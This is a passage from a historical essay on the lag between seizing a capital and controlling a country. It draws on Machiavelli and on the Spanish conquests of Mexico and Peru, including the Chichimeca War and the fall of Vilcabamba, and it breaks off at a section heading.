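Machiavelli compares the Ottoman Empire with France. The sultan governed through administrators whom he appointed and moved as he pleased, so an invader would struggle to enter without a local lord to invite him in. Once the invader had destroyed the sultan's armies and family, nobody else would have the standing to lead a revolt. The king of France ruled among hereditary lords who had their own subjects and privileges. An invader could always find a discontented baron to help him enter, but afterwards he would face both the barons he had defeated and the ones who had helped him, and could neither satisfy them nor kill them all.

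Machiavelli's argument is about who might lead a revolt. A related argument, about administration, is that a centralised state has tax rolls, courts and officials used to taking orders from the capital. A conqueror who keeps those officials can start collecting revenue at once. In a society without a centre, the conqueror has to create the offices and persuade people to obey them. The usual test cases are the Mapuche of Chile and the Maya of Yucatán, who had no single capital.

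If Machiavelli is right, centralised states should be hard to seize and quick to control, and states full of barons should be the opposite. A list of conquests in which the capital fell quickly would therefore tend to over-represent states like France, his example, which are easy to enter and hard to hold. Quick seizures and long delays in gaining control would then appear together because the same weakness in the defeated state causes both, even if a quick seizure did nothing to prolong the war.

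Machiavelli picked examples that suited his argument, and he acknowledged that the difference can fade. Rome faced frequent rebellions in Spain, France and Greece while people there remembered their old principalities, and held those countries securely once the people had forgotten them.

### Terrain and distance

Quinlivan's ratio does not account for how far apart people live. If a garrison can control everything within 15 kilometres, about a day's march there and back, it covers roughly 700 square kilometres, and a country of 500,000 square kilometres needs about 700 garrisons. If mountains halve that distance, each garrison covers a quarter of the area, and the country needs about 2,800. An army of 200,000 could put about 280 soldiers in each garrison on the plains but only about 70 in the mountains, where a small post is also easier to ambush.

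According to Kalyvas, terrain and distance from provincial military bases are among the best predictors of where insurgents operate. Rough terrain includes swamps, rice fields and the high hedges of the Vendée in western France. During the Second World War, geography seems to have mattered more than political preference in the Peloponnese, in southern Greece. Right-wing parties were stronger in the mountains before and after the war, and the left was stronger in the plains and towns. During the war the pattern reversed, and the right-wing battalions that collaborated with the German occupiers lost their popularity in the mountains.

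Administrative boundaries, as well as physical distance, can make an area hard to control. RENAMO, a rebel movement in Mozambique, put some of its bases near the boundaries between districts, where local officials could claim that the rebels were somebody else's responsibility.

Provinces should therefore submit roughly in order of how easily troops can reach them, with remote and rugged ones last. New roads should shorten the lag even if the number of soldiers stays the same. In 1921, an American officer in the Dominican Republic argued that a highway would give the central government more control over political conditions.

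### Quarrels among the conquerors

Conquerors who fight one another pull troops out of the provinces and may arm local allies. A governor also has little reason to accept terms from a commander whose rival could cancel them next year.

Machiavelli thought that Alexander's successors had no serious trouble except what they made for themselves. In his account, they kept the empire despite their wars with one another because no local lords remained to exploit those wars. Quarrels among the conquerors may therefore prolong a conquest mainly where the defeated society still has leaders of its own. Rivalry can also speed up the early stages, as in the race for Quito that Pedro de Alvarado lost.

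If quarrels among the conquerors are a major cause of the delay, resistance should revive while they are fighting each other and weaken once one of them wins. Testing this requires dates for both the quarrels and the resistance, because the total length of the conquest doesn't show whether the two rose and fell together.

### Where the predictions conflict

| Point of conflict | Competing predictions | Observation that would help to separate them |
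|---|---|---|
| Killing the ruler | Longer lag if only he could make others surrender; shorter if he was the only person who could lead a revolt | Among states with appointed governors, whether provinces submitted sooner when the ruler lived, and whether they did so on his orders |
| Reinforcements | A shorter lag wherever they serve, if numbers are the constraint; little effect unless they stay in one place, if information is | Two similar districts with equal numbers of troops, one with permanent garrisons and the other with periodic sweeps |
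| Crowded plains and empty mountains | Plains cost more to control if population sets the requirement; mountains cost more if terrain does | The number of troops each province needed before it paid tax regularly |
| Highland holdouts | Resistance lasts because of the mountains, or because the people there never had a central government | Centralised highland states compared with uncentralised peoples on open plains |

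The last comparison is the hardest to make because remote and rugged country often has both few roads and weak central government. Evidence that highland peoples held out longest therefore supports both explanations. Changes within a single district are more useful evidence. If a district submits soon after a road reaches it, and its political organisation has stayed the same, distance is the more likely explanation. If its chiefs accept a common ruler, he makes terms, and the district then submits as a whole without a new road or garrison, the more likely explanation is hierarchy or bargaining.

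The two explanations that involve a ruler are easier to tell apart by what his officials do after he is gone. In both cases they keep working. Where Machiavelli's account holds, they send their revenue to the conqueror. Where the problem is that no one is left who can surrender, they send him nothing, and each waits to see what terms the others get.

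## Mexico after the fall of Tenochtitlan

The Spanish captured the Aztec ruler within months of arriving in Mexico, but they needed almost two more years to take his capital for good. Hernán Cortés marched inland from Veracruz in August 1519. On the way he fought and then allied with the Tlaxcalans, who were enemies of the Aztecs. Tenochtitlan was an island city with three causeways to the mainland, and World History Encyclopedia puts its population at more than 200,000. On 8 November the emperor, Moctezuma, met Cortés on a causeway and let him into the city.

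Cortés took Moctezuma prisoner, but in mid-1520 the inhabitants drove the Spanish out, and Moctezuma died in the same weeks. The Spanish returned with a much larger army and besieged the city for 75 days, according to Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*. The last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, surrendered on 13 August 1521. That date is a better starting point than Moctezuma's capture for measuring how long the Spanish took to gain control of Mexico, because the Aztecs expelled them within eight months of the capture.

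### The besieging army

Restall argues in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), an essay for Oxford University Press, that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the attackers. He puts the number of Spaniards at one thousand by the end of the siege, which implies a total force of more than 100,000. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, who spoke the Aztecs' language, and most of those had been Aztec subjects. Origins gives "a few thousand" Spaniards, so the exact share is uncertain, but the allies still outnumber them many times over in that account.

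The siege depended on the Spaniards' Nahua allies. In one battle at the end of June, the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, about a tenth of the company. They executed the captives on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of these allies then went home. They returned in July, after hunger, disease and house-to-house fighting had forced the defenders back into one district of the island.

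When Tenochtitlan fell, Cortés was one partner in the victorious coalition, and at first not obviously the strongest. In Restall's account, the city-states of Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were poised to consolidate power in the region. A year later, according to a letter by Cortés that SuperSummary cites, the Spanish were still strengthening their fortifications and relying on native allies. They governed most people through native rulers and nobles. Campaigns in and around the former empire went on for another 26 years, and native fighters still outnumbered Spaniards on the Spanish side.

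### The Mixtón War, 1540–42

The most dangerous of these campaigns took place in New Galicia, in western Mexico, outside the old Aztec Empire. Nuño de Guzmán had conquered the region with particular harshness. Spaniards there then received *encomiendas*, grants of the labour and tribute of native communities, and many abused them. In 1540 Francisco Vázquez de Coronado took many of the local Spaniards on an expedition north. With the colony short of men, the Caxcanes and neighbouring peoples rose under Tenamaxtli, according to Infoplease's *Mixtón War*. Encyclopedia.com's *Mixtón War* adds that religious leaders promised the rebels a divinely sanctioned victory and material rewards.

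The rebels fortified Mixtón, Nochistlán and other mountain towns, and the first Spanish attacks on them failed. Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought in the conquests of Mexico and Guatemala, died in one attack when his horse fell on him. By late 1541 Guadalajara was in danger, and the acting governor, Cristóbal de Oñate, had appealed to the viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, for help. Mendoza arrived with around 180 horsemen and a large body of Tlaxcalan and Aztec troops. His army retook the hill towns one after another in hard fighting, and the war ended in 1542.

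Both reference articles call the war a revolt or rebellion, which implies that Spain already ruled the province. The historian Ida Altman treats it as part of a longer conquest that she dates from 1524 to 1550. UBC Press's summary of her book, *The War for Mexico's West*, describes how the uprising drew in thousands of people from many communities and exposed the Spanish failure in the region. If Altman is right, the people on the hilltops were closer to holdouts than to rebels. Their war is much less famous than the siege of Tenochtitlan. *Uuden Galician valloitus*, a Finnish review of Altman's book, attributes this neglect to the success stories of Cortés and Pizarro, which have also dominated accounts of other conquests.

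### The war for the silver road

Between 1546 and 1548 prospectors found rich veins of silver at Zacatecas, on the plateau north of the old Aztec lands. The road from Mexico City to the mines crossed the hunting grounds of nomadic peoples whom the Spanish lumped together as Chichimecas. They began attacking travellers and settlements in 1550, and the war that followed lasted until 1590. Its main historian is Philip Wayne Powell, whom Colston (1978) calls the "acknowledged doyen" of the subject in a review of one of his books. In *Génesis del presidio como institución fronteriza, 1569-1600*, Powell works mostly from Spanish official papers and calls the Chichimecas primitive, so he is more reliable on what the Spanish did and paid than on why the Chichimecas fought.

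The raiders wanted goods, especially clothing. They chose the place for each ambush, often attacked at dawn, and escaped into ravines that their pursuers did not know. According to Powell, they had no strong leadership until the 1580s, which made diplomacy almost impossible. In theory, this situation leads to long wars, because no one could have surrendered on behalf of all the bands.

For almost twenty years the colonial government did very little. Ranchers and innkeepers fortified their houses, merchants hired armed riders, and large wagons sometimes served as small forts. In 1567 an officer went north to proclaim peace and an amnesty, and the Chichimecas ignored him.

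Viceroy Martín Enríquez, who took office in 1568, began the first systematic defence. By the end of 1569 he had apparently begun building two forts on the road and sent twelve salaried soldiers to garrison them. Five more forts followed, and the poet Fernán González de Eslava compared the seven to the seven sacraments. These *presidios* sheltered travellers and supplied escorts for the wagons.

The raids still grew worse from the late 1570s, as the Chichimecas attacked in larger groups, used horses and some guns they had captured, and beat armed horsemen in open country. In 1579 they attacked a train of eighty wagons. Roque Núñez, one of the most experienced Spanish captains, died near Zacatecas while leading forty well-armed riders.

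In November 1580 the frontier's commanders met at the fort of Cuicillo and decided to build more presidios, recruit more soldiers and raise a soldier's pay from 150 to 450 pesos a year. Four captains missed the meeting because they were out on reprisal raids. Afterward the general had to escort a shipment of silver himself, because it had been waiting at the fort for protection and nobody else was free. By 1590 the Spanish had set up more than fifty presidios, though not all of them operated at once.

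Heavy raiding lasted through most of the 1580s despite the arrival of more soldiers. This is only weak evidence that the reinforcements were useless, because the government sent them in response to the raids.

### War by fire and blood

Many frontiersmen wanted the government to wage unrestrained war, "by fire and blood". Enríquez called several conferences on the question, which concluded that such a war was just. But he limited how soldiers could punish the Chichimecas, and for most of his term he restricted the soldiers to guarding roads. Powell (1960), in *Peacemaking on North America's First Frontier*, describes captains who complained that the government demanded a full trial for every raider. He also mentions that an attempt at full-scale war roughly twenty years before the peace did not end the raids. Supporters of harsher methods could still blame the restrictions, so the Spanish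 record does not show what an unlimited war would have achieved.

Some people on the Spanish side also profited from the fighting, because soldiers could sell captives as slaves. In the mining camp of Mazapil in 1569, Costanza de Andrade rented military equipment to soldiers for a share of what they earned from Chichimeca slaves. The Marquis of Villamanrique, viceroy from 1585 to 1590, decided that the soldiers were keeping the war going. He enforced a ban on enslaving Chichimecas, even those captured in war, and tried to abolish the system of presidios, or forts. Settlers and veterans opposed him so strongly that many of the forts survived.

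### Peace by purchase

Villamanrique also began negotiating with the Chichimecas and supplying them with goods. His successor, Luis de Velasco, continued the policy but kept the presidios. Powell calls the result a *paz comprada*, a purchased peace, and dates it from 1590 to 1603.

Captains who had fought the Chichimecas became their official protectors and handed out food, clothing, blankets and farm tools at the king's expense. When Captain Francisco de Urdiñola passed through Zacatecas with six chiefs of the Guachichiles, the largest Chichimeca nation, each chief received a blanket, a butcher's knife and a pair of leather shoes. Chiefs generally received better goods than their followers. Contractors supplied thousands of cattle to feed the new settlements, and officials sent reading primers in batches of 150 to 300.

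The crown also paid people to show the nomads how to live as farmers. In 1591 nearly a thousand Tlaxcalans, descendants of Cortés's allies, travelled north in a hundred wagons to settle among the nomads. The crown still used force. In April 1592 warriors from San Andrés killed about sixty of the Tlaxcalan settlers. Captain Miguel Caldera, the leading negotiator of the peace, put down the uprising with a small company that included Guachichil volunteers under two of their own chiefs.

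Some of the prices survive:

| Item | Cost to the crown |
|---|---|
| A presidio soldier before the 1580 conference | 150 pesos a year |
| A presidio soldier at the rate agreed in 1580 | 450 pesos a year |
| A veteran employed to teach farming | 500 pesos a year |
| Wages for native workers building a convent, 1593 | 400 pesos per instalment, renewed until the convent was finished |

At the 1580 rate, a garrison of twelve cost 5,400 pesos a year, enough to employ ten farming instructors. These figures do not show that the peace cost less than the war, because they are prices for single items and Velasco was paying for soldiers as well as gifts. Powell claims that defence and reprisals had been so expensive and ineffective that the government turned to buying peace.

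It is also hard to say how much the gifts contributed to the peace. By 1590 the Chichimecas had leaders the Spanish could negotiate with, slave raiding no longer had a legal justification, and there were soldiers along the roads. These changes all came within about a decade. Velasco did not think force alone had brought peace. In October 1590 he told the king that punishing the groups still hostile would be easy, but he feared it would restart the war along the whole frontier.

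If regular payment of tax is the test of control, the peace on this frontier is an odd case, because the Spanish crown kept paying the Chichimecas it claimed to rule. In 1602 it still employed a farmer to tend their crops at Venado. The roads were safer and the mines could operate, which was most of what the Spanish wanted from the region, but the bargain the Chichimecas had agreed to in 1590 fell short of ordinary obedience.

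### Letters, petitions and accounts

Readers in Spain had little reason to expect a long war, because the conquerors had been announcing success since 1519. The crown issued licences and titles, but the conquistadors raised the money. Their leaders could go to prison if they failed to deliver what they had promised, and could ask for offices and income if they succeeded. Restall, quoted by SuperSummary, says that the conquistadors "prematurely anticipated the completion of Conquest campaigns". Cortés wrote to the king that he had subdued a large stretch of the coast when he had barely begun. Such letters also tended to claim that native people had submitted willingly, which made later resistance look like treason.

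Royal chroniclers then repeated the claims, since their job was to glorify Spain. Even a sceptical historian can rely too heavily on this material. Dyck reports that Restall, in the afterword to the 2021 edition of his book, admits he was not sceptical enough of Bernal Díaz's description of the Valley of Mexico.

In March 1582, ranchers and veteran captains on the northern frontier sent the government a long petition about the Chichimeca War. They were asking for more help, so they had reason to exaggerate the danger. Later, when royal inspectors audited the officers who had managed the peace, witnesses had reason to praise those officers. A friar testifying on behalf of Captain Gabriel Ortiz de Fuenmayor said that the captain, with a single servant, had walked into a crowd of more than 300 armed rebels, dragged out the woman who led them and had her hanged. The friar had not been in charge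 of the local convent at the time and was repeating what he had heard.

Treasury accounts are better evidence of whether the war had ended than any conqueror's letter. The Zacatecas accounts for 1581 to 1583 list payments to each presidio and name its soldiers, which suggests that the war continued. An official could pad a payroll, but he probably would not have invented a line of forts in a region already at peace.

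### The myth of completion

Restall uses the term "myth of completion" for the belief that Spaniards finished the conquest soon after they arrived. His first objection, in a passage quoted by SuperSummary, is that a two-year war against the Aztecs ended in 1521, but the wars of conquest in most of greater Mexico began then. Powell had made a similar point earlier in *Franciscans on the Silver Frontier of Old Mexico*, writing that there were many conquests of Mexico and that Cortés "merely began" the country's subjugation.

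Restall also argues that armed conquest never ended across Spanish America as a whole. In the passage on Far Outliers, he points to the Yaqui of northern Mexico, who were still resisting in the modern period, and to the Maya of Yucatán. In 1847 the Maya pushed the colonial frontier back to its sixteenth-century position, and some Maya polities lasted into the early twentieth century.

Even in the provinces that Spain held, he considers the colonial peace largely an illusion. Revolts were common, but most were local and easy to suppress, so they looked minor beside the wars of Europe. The largest could be serious. Lumen Learning's *Indigenous Efforts Against Colonialism* lists the Pueblo revolt of 1680 alongside the Mixtón War. Native leaders also often preferred compromise to open confrontation, which made the colony look more peaceful.

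Restall also points out that native religious traditions survived, often mixed with Christianity, and that the Spanish did not force most people to speak Spanish. Native communities kept their own elders, who judged disputes and defended the community's interests in colonial courts. Spaniards considered these people subjects of the king, while the people felt at least as subject to their own lords. Restall considers both sides partly right and partly mistaken.

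These arguments concern different territories, and each territory gives a different lag.

| End of the conquest | Territory | Years after August 1521 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | The capital | 0 |
| End of the Mixtón War, 1542 | New Galicia | About 21 |
| End of Restall's "conquest period", 1547 | The former Aztec Empire and adjacent areas | About 26 |
| Official recognition of the Chichimeca peace, 1590 | The northern plateau | About 69 |
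| Disappearance of the last independent Maya polities, early twentieth century | Yucatán | About 380 or more |

The Aztecs had not ruled New Galicia, the northern plateau or Yucatán. By Restall's dates, Spanish control of the Aztec empire itself therefore came at most 26 years after its capital fell in 1521. The 69 years for the northern plateau also include about 25 before the silver strikes, when the Spanish had little reason to control it. *Silver and Blood* (2019), a Spanish undergraduate thesis, instead treats the northern fighting from 1540 to 1600 as one war, which would mean counting from the Mixtón War.

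### Was Spain already dominant?

A defender of the early date can accept nearly all of Restall's evidence and still argue that Spain was already dominant. On this view, villages ran their own affairs because the Spanish allowed it, and no native power could have replaced the Spanish in central Mexico.

The Mixtón War is good evidence for this reply. In 1541 Mendoza took Aztec and Tlaxcalan soldiers hundreds of kilometres west to fight for a Spanish province. Twenty years earlier the two peoples had fought on opposite sides of the siege. If either had thought the Spanish were weak, the war was an excellent chance to turn on them. Native self-government also fits the reply better than Restall allows. He says himself that Spanish officials permitted part of it, and a community that takes its case to a Spanish court has accepted that the court can decide it.

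Spanish dominance was not yet secure in the first years after the siege. Tens of thousands of allies had left in June 1521 when the Spanish seemed to be losing, and in 1522 Cortés was still fortifying his position among allies who vastly outnumbered his men. Those allies also wanted something in return for their support. Indigenous Mexico's *Who Were the Chichimecas* notes that native auxiliaries from the south could ride horses and carry side arms, which the Spanish forbade to other Indians. Spanish dominance in central Mexico probably became secure at some point between 1522 and 1541, and it rested on arrangements that the allies had reasons to keep.

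Dominating central Mexico did not give the Spanish what they wanted in the north. The viceroy could appoint judges, tax the centre and pay for dozens of forts, but in 1580, almost sixty years after Cuauhtémoc's surrender, he still needed armed escorts to move silver safely by road from Zacatecas.

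## Peru from Cajamarca to the fall of Vilcabamba

Francisco Pizarro captured Atahualpa, the ruler of the Inca Empire, at Cajamarca in the northern highlands on 16 November 1532. He entered Cusco, the capital, on 15 November 1533, after defeating an army under Quizquiz, one of Atahualpa's generals.

Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother Huáscar. His subjects still obeyed him in captivity, and when he ordered them to collect a ransom, they brought in more than 18 tonnes of gold and silver. The Spanish killed him anyway in July 1533.

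### Ruling through an Inca

Pizarro still wanted an Inca who could give orders on his behalf. He first chose Túpac Huallpa, who, like Atahualpa and Huáscar, was a son of Huayna Capac, the ruler before the civil war. Túpac Huallpa died at Jauja within about two months, and Pizarro turned to another brother, Manco Inca. Manco had been hiding from Quizquiz's troops, so he had good reason to see the Spanish as allies. He met Pizarro the day before the Spanish entered Cusco, and they crowned him in December.

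The arrangement lasted a little over two years. Manco's son, Titu Cusi Yupanqui (1992), describes how it broke down in *Instrucción al licenciado don Lope García de Castro*, an account he dictated in 1570. Francisco's brother Gonzalo Pizarro chained Manco by the neck and feet for more than two months, while Manco's people stripped off their ornaments and filled a large house with them. Gonzalo also demanded Cura Ocllo, who was both Manco's sister and his wife. Manco dressed up another woman, Inguill, and gave her to him instead.

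Titu Cusi addressed his account to Lope García de Castro, a former governor of Peru, hoping he would plead the family's case at the Spanish court. Gillen (2013), in *Rethinking Titu Cusi Yupanqui's Negotiations with Spanish Peru for Vilcabamba's Surrender*, reads the account as part of that negotiation. To excuse the rebellion of his father, Manco, Titu Cusi needed to blame Spaniards, and Gonzalo Pizarro was a safe choice because he had later rebelled against the king. Titu Cusi also takes care to point out that Francisco Pizarro was away in Lima at the time. Other accounts say that a third brother, Juan, imprisoned Manco in November 1535 after an attempted escape. The Spanish certainly mistreated Manco, but Titu Cusi's account is not reliable evidence of which of them did it.

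### The rebellion of 1536

Hernando Pizarro, a fourth brother, released Manco in January 1536. On 18 April Hernando let him leave Cusco to hold religious ceremonies in the Yucay valley and bring back gold, but Manco went to meet his commanders.

According to Titu Cusi, captains were to bring troops from all four quarters of the empire within twenty days. Quizo Yupanqui, who commanded near Lima, was to attack the Spanish there on the same day Manco attacked Cusco. The Spanish had installed Manco because people obeyed an Inca, and he now used that obedience to raise an army against them.

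On 5 May, Manco Inca's men occupied Sacsayhuamán, the fortress above Cusco, which the Spanish had left empty. The next day they came down into the city, set the thatched roofs alight with heated stones and burning arrows, and took most of the streets. About 190 Spaniards, 80 of them with horses, held out around the main square with several thousand native auxiliaries. The Incas put up obstacles to hem in the cavalry and threw weighted cords to tangle the horses' legs. According to Titu Cusi, they also opened the irrigation canals so that any Spaniard who tried to ride away would sink into the flooded fields.

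After about a week the Spanish decided they could not survive without the fortress of Sacsayhuamán. Juan Pizarro broke out with fifty horsemen and rode off as if making for Lima. In Titu Cusi's version, the besiegers shouted that the Spanish were off to Castile and left their positions to chase them or cut them off. The horsemen then turned and attacked the fortress from the side facing away from the city. A stone struck Juan on the head and he died of the wound, but the Spanish and their allies climbed the walls with ladders and took the fortress. Inca counterattacks over the following days failed to recover it.

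The Incas did much better in the mountains than on the coast. Francisco Pizarro sent four relief expeditions from Lima, and Quizo Yupanqui's forces destroyed them, killing nearly 500 Spaniards. Andean fighters sometimes rolled boulders down onto Spaniards in the valleys, which, Gillen notes, could make a path deadly. But when Quizo Yupanqui then attacked Lima, on the open coast where cavalry could charge, the attack failed and he died.

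At Cusco the fighting became a series of daily skirmishes, which the Incas suspended at each new moon. The Spanish cut off the hands of captured men and had orders to kill any woman they caught. Hernando attacked Manco's headquarters at Ollantaytambo and lost. Manco then planned another assault on Cusco, but a Spanish cavalry party found his army by chance, and the Spanish attacked first, at night. Manco lifted the siege in early March 1537, after ten months.

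### Why the siege failed

Titu Cusi blames the defeat on a delay. Manco's general, Vila Oma, had the Spanish surrounded and asked for permission to finish them. Manco told him to let them suffer as Manco himself had suffered, and promised to come the next day. After the defeat, the captains reminded Manco of this order. Manco wondered how so many men had let so few escape, and whether the Spaniards' god had helped them.

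A lost day may have mattered in the first week, before the Spanish held Sacsayhuamán, but it cannot explain the ten months that followed. Even Titu Cusi admits that the Spanish had a great deal of native help. He describes two of Manco's brothers fighting for them at the fortress with a large following, alongside troops from the Cañari and Chachapoya, two peoples the Incas had ruled. Cañari guards then helped keep the Incas from retaking the fortress.

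The garrison survived because of these allies and the fortress. Manco probably left more because of Diego de Almagro, Francisco Pizarro's partner, who was returning from an expedition to Chile with a fresh Spanish army.

### Forty thousand or four hundred thousand

Most modern accounts put Manco's army at 100,000 to 200,000 men, though some estimates go as low as 40,000. Titu Cusi says that more than 400,000 men surrounded the city.

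Nobody is known to have counted the army that besieged Cusco in 1536. Titu Cusi was at most a small child then, and he gave his figure 34 years later through a friar and a scribe. He had reason to exaggerate, because a huge army showed how much of the empire had answered his father's call. Spaniards who had survived the siege and wanted rewards for it had just as much reason, so the two sides' agreement on a large number is weak evidence.

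The army's food needs give a rough check on its size. If each man ate three-quarters of a kilogram of maize a day, 400,000 men needed 300 tonnes daily. A llama carries about 30 kilograms, so that is 10,000 llama loads a day, against 1,000 for an army of 40,000. Inca officials were good at moving supplies, but it is hard to believe they could feed 400,000 men for more than a short time.

Titu Cusi's figures for a smaller battle also look inflated. He says that his father routed more than 200 Spaniards at Orongoy, and that women lined up on a ridge with lances to look like soldiers. Modern accounts of what seems to be the same fight, in 1538, put the number of Spaniards at about thirty.

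Even 40,000 besiegers would have outnumbered the 190 Spaniards by about 200 to one, so the uncertainty hardly affects that comparison. It matters much more once the auxiliaries are included. If there were 5,000 of them, the besiegers outnumbered the defenders by about 8 to one on the lowest estimate and 77 to one on the highest.

### Manco in Vilcabamba

Manco gave up the highlands in 1537 and retreated to Vitcos, which Titu Cusi put at about thirty leagues from Cusco, and then into the forests of Vilcabamba. The Spanish surprised him at Vitcos during a feast. He escaped, but they took the mummies of his ancestors, a large herd of llamas, and Titu Cusi. Titu Cusi lived in a Spaniard's house in Cusco for part of his childhood, until Manco's messengers smuggled him out.

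Liliana Regalado de Hurtado, who edited the 1992 edition of Titu Cusi's account, cites the historian Edmundo Guillén's view that Manco was fighting three wars at once, against the Spanish, his own brothers, and peoples who had risen against Inca rule. The Huanca of the Jauja region had joined the Spanish, and Manco marched against them. Titu Cusi says that Manco killed the attendants of the Huanca's chief idol, had the idol dragged twenty leagues with a rope round its neck, and threw it into a river.

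Of Manco's brothers, Paullu did him the most harm. The Spanish crowned Paullu in Manco's place, and Paullu's position depended on Manco staying away. In 1537 Almagro was quarrelling with the Pizarros over Cusco and tried to win Manco to his side. Regalado thinks Paullu probably blocked the agreement. In 1539 Paullu accompanied Gonzalo Pizarro's expedition into Vilcabamba. Manco beheaded two other brothers who had come with the Spanish, and escaped by swimming across a river. The Spanish captured Cura Ocllo and shot her to death with arrows on the way back.

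Paullu helped the Spanish hold Cusco but made it harder for them to settle with Manco. His sudden death around 1549 also obstructed a settlement with Manco's son Sayri Túpac, who was preparing to leave Vilcabamba but stayed because the death looked like a bad omen or a Spanish trick.

### Spanish quarrels and Inca negotiations

The two sides talked repeatedly. The table follows Regalado's summary of a list by Guillén.

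| Years | Spanish negotiator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1537 | Diego de Almagro | No agreement, probably because of Paullu |
| 1539 | Francisco Pizarro | Manco distrusted him, and the killing of Cura Ocllo ended the contacts |
| 1541 | A lieutenant of Pizarro's in Huamanga | Pizarro's death interrupted the talks |
| 1542–43 | Cristóbal Vaca de Castro, the governor | The arrival of the first viceroy and the disorder in the colony cut them short |
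| 1548 | Pedro de la Gasca, sent to restore royal authority | The Incas vaguely agreed to keep talking |
| 1550–58 | Officials, and finally Viceroy Andrés Hurtado de Mendoza | Sayri Túpac left Vilcabamba with a small following |

Almagro seized Cusco in 1537 and imprisoned Hernando and Gonzalo Pizarro. The Pizarros defeated him the next year, and his supporters killed Francisco Pizarro in 1541. Gonzalo then led a rebellion against the crown until La Gasca defeated him in 1548. These conflicts clearly prolonged Vilcabamba's independence by ending two rounds of talks and keeping Spanish armies busy fighting one another. Spanish fugitives from these conflicts also sheltered with Manco and taught his men to use captured weapons.

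In 1544 or 1545 some of those guests, supporters of Almagro's party, stabbed Manco to death during a game of *herrón*, in which players throw an iron ring. Manco's men killed them as they fled. There were seven killers according to Titu Cusi and six according to *Toward a Canon in Latin American Political Thought*. *Toward a Canon in Latin American Political Thought* blames Spanish officials, who are supposed to have offered the men clemency for the murder. Regalado thinks such a plot is hard to prove and a quarrel that got out of hand is more likely.

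Vilcabamba continued to hold out after Manco's murder, whoever was behind it. His followers accepted Sayri Túpac, still a child, as ruler, and regents governed for him. Vilcabamba survived for 24 years after Gonzalo's defeat. Smaller Spanish revolts followed that defeat, but the big civil wars were over, so those wars cannot explain the second half of the delay.

### Two settlements that changed little

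Sayri Túpac renounced his claim to the empire, accepted baptism and received rich estates in the Yucay valley. He left the red fringe, the mark of an Inca ruler, in Vilcabamba, and most of the nobility stayed there too. Regalado judges that the Spanish got the worse of the deal, since they had put an important valley back under Inca control while the other Incas remained defiant. Guillén even thinks the departure was a ruse to gain the valley.

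Sayri Túpac died in about 1560, and his brother Titu Cusi, a more dangerous neighbour to the Spanish, took over openly. When some Indians under a Spaniard's control fled ill-treatment and came to him, an official in Cusco threatened him with war. Titu Cusi went out to meet the official on the road and returned with more than 500 Indians from various places. He guessed that raids like this were one reason the Spanish wanted peace.

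García de Castro and Titu Cusi agreed the Treaty of Acobamba in 1566. Titu Cusi renounced his kingdoms in favour of the king, admitted priests and accepted a Spanish magistrate. His son was to marry Sayri Túpac's daughter, Beatriz. In July 1567 the magistrate, Diego Rodríguez de Figueroa, took up his post in Vilcabamba and put up a gallows as a sign of royal authority. Titu Cusi accepted baptism the following year. By 1569 the governor was offering him an income of about 5,000 pesos to settle elsewhere, but he never left.

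Juan de Matienzo, a Spanish judge who negotiated with Titu Cusi, concluded that he was offering hollow allegiance in exchange for autonomy. Many historians have also thought he was playing for time. Gillen objects that this reading assumes the conquest was inevitable, and argues that Titu Cusi was seriously trying to get the best terms for a surrender. Matienzo was a hostile witness, since he also called Titu Cusi a bastard and a usurper. But hard bargaining and playing for time are difficult to tell apart, and Titu Cusi could have been doing both. For most of the 1560s, the Spanish preferred to offer him money rather than send an army.

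### Toledo's war

Francisco de Toledo, who became viceroy in 1569, destroyed the Inca government in exile and carried out a wholesale resettlement of the native population (Rowe 1957). The resettlement began in 1570 and continued throughout his time in office.

Titu Cusi died suddenly in 1571, probably of pneumonia. His followers blamed the friar who had nursed him, and killed both the friar and Titu Cusi's mestizo secretary. Inca warriors then killed an envoy from the viceroy, Toledo. Toledo declared war on 14 April 1572 and sent an army with native allies under Martín Hurtado de Arbieto. The first battle took place on 1 June, and a fort surrendered to Spanish artillery on 23 June. The next day the Spanish entered Vilcabamba, which its inhabitants had burned and abandoned. Soldiers later caught the new ruler, Túpac Amaru, and Toledo had him executed in Cusco in September.

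The Spanish had lived beside Vilcabamba for 35 years, and took it 71 days after declaring war. The speed suggests that, at least by the 1560s, they had lacked the will to conquer it more than the strength. This does not explain the late 1530s, when they tried and failed.

### Peru under each dating rule

The table measures the lag from Atahualpa's capture on 16 November 1532. Measuring it from the entry into Cusco instead would shorten every later figure by a year.

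| Rule | Event and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Capture of the ruler | Cajamarca, 16 November 1532 | None |
| Capture of the capital | Entry into Cusco, 15 November 1533 | 364 days |
| Annexation | Royal grant of the governorship to Pizarro, July 1529 | More than 3 years before the seizure |
| Fall in violence below 1,000 battle deaths a year | No counts survive; perhaps about 1539 | Perhaps 7 years |
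| Effective authority over most of the former empire | After the siege of Cusco ended in March 1537, and by 1561 | Between 4 and 29 years |
| Formal surrender or treaty | Sayri Túpac's settlement, about 1558; Treaty of Acobamba, 1566 | About 25 years; about 34 years |
| Regular tax or tribute | Varied by district; in Vilcabamba, after 1572 | More than 39 years for Vilcabamba |
| Subjugation, on Baty's test of no army in the field | Fall of Vilcabamba, 24 June 1572 | 39 years 7 months |
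| Defeat of the last organised rival | Execution of Túpac Amaru, September 1572 | 39 years 10 months |

The annexation date gives the oddest result, a negative lag, because Charles I gave Pizarro the right to conquer and govern Peru before Pizarro had conquered any of it. The violence threshold does not work much better. The Correlates of War Project originally counted only deaths on the conqueror's side for wars of this type, and by that count the rebellion of 1536 might not qualify as a war. The relief expeditions lost nearly 500 Spaniards and the Cusco garrison had only 190, so the total could reach 1,000 only if native auxiliaries were included.

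The range for effective authority is wide because it is unclear whom people were obeying. By the end of the 1530s Spaniards controlled most of the highlands, but for much of the next decade many of them were fighting the king's officials. A village that handed its maize to a supporter of Gonzalo Pizarro in 1546 was under Spanish rule but hardly under the crown's. The year 1548 is a better starting date for royal authority. The upper limit of 1561 comes from Regalado, who describes the Spanish government as firmly established in the Andes by the time Sayri Túpac died.

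### Does Vilcabamba justify 1572?

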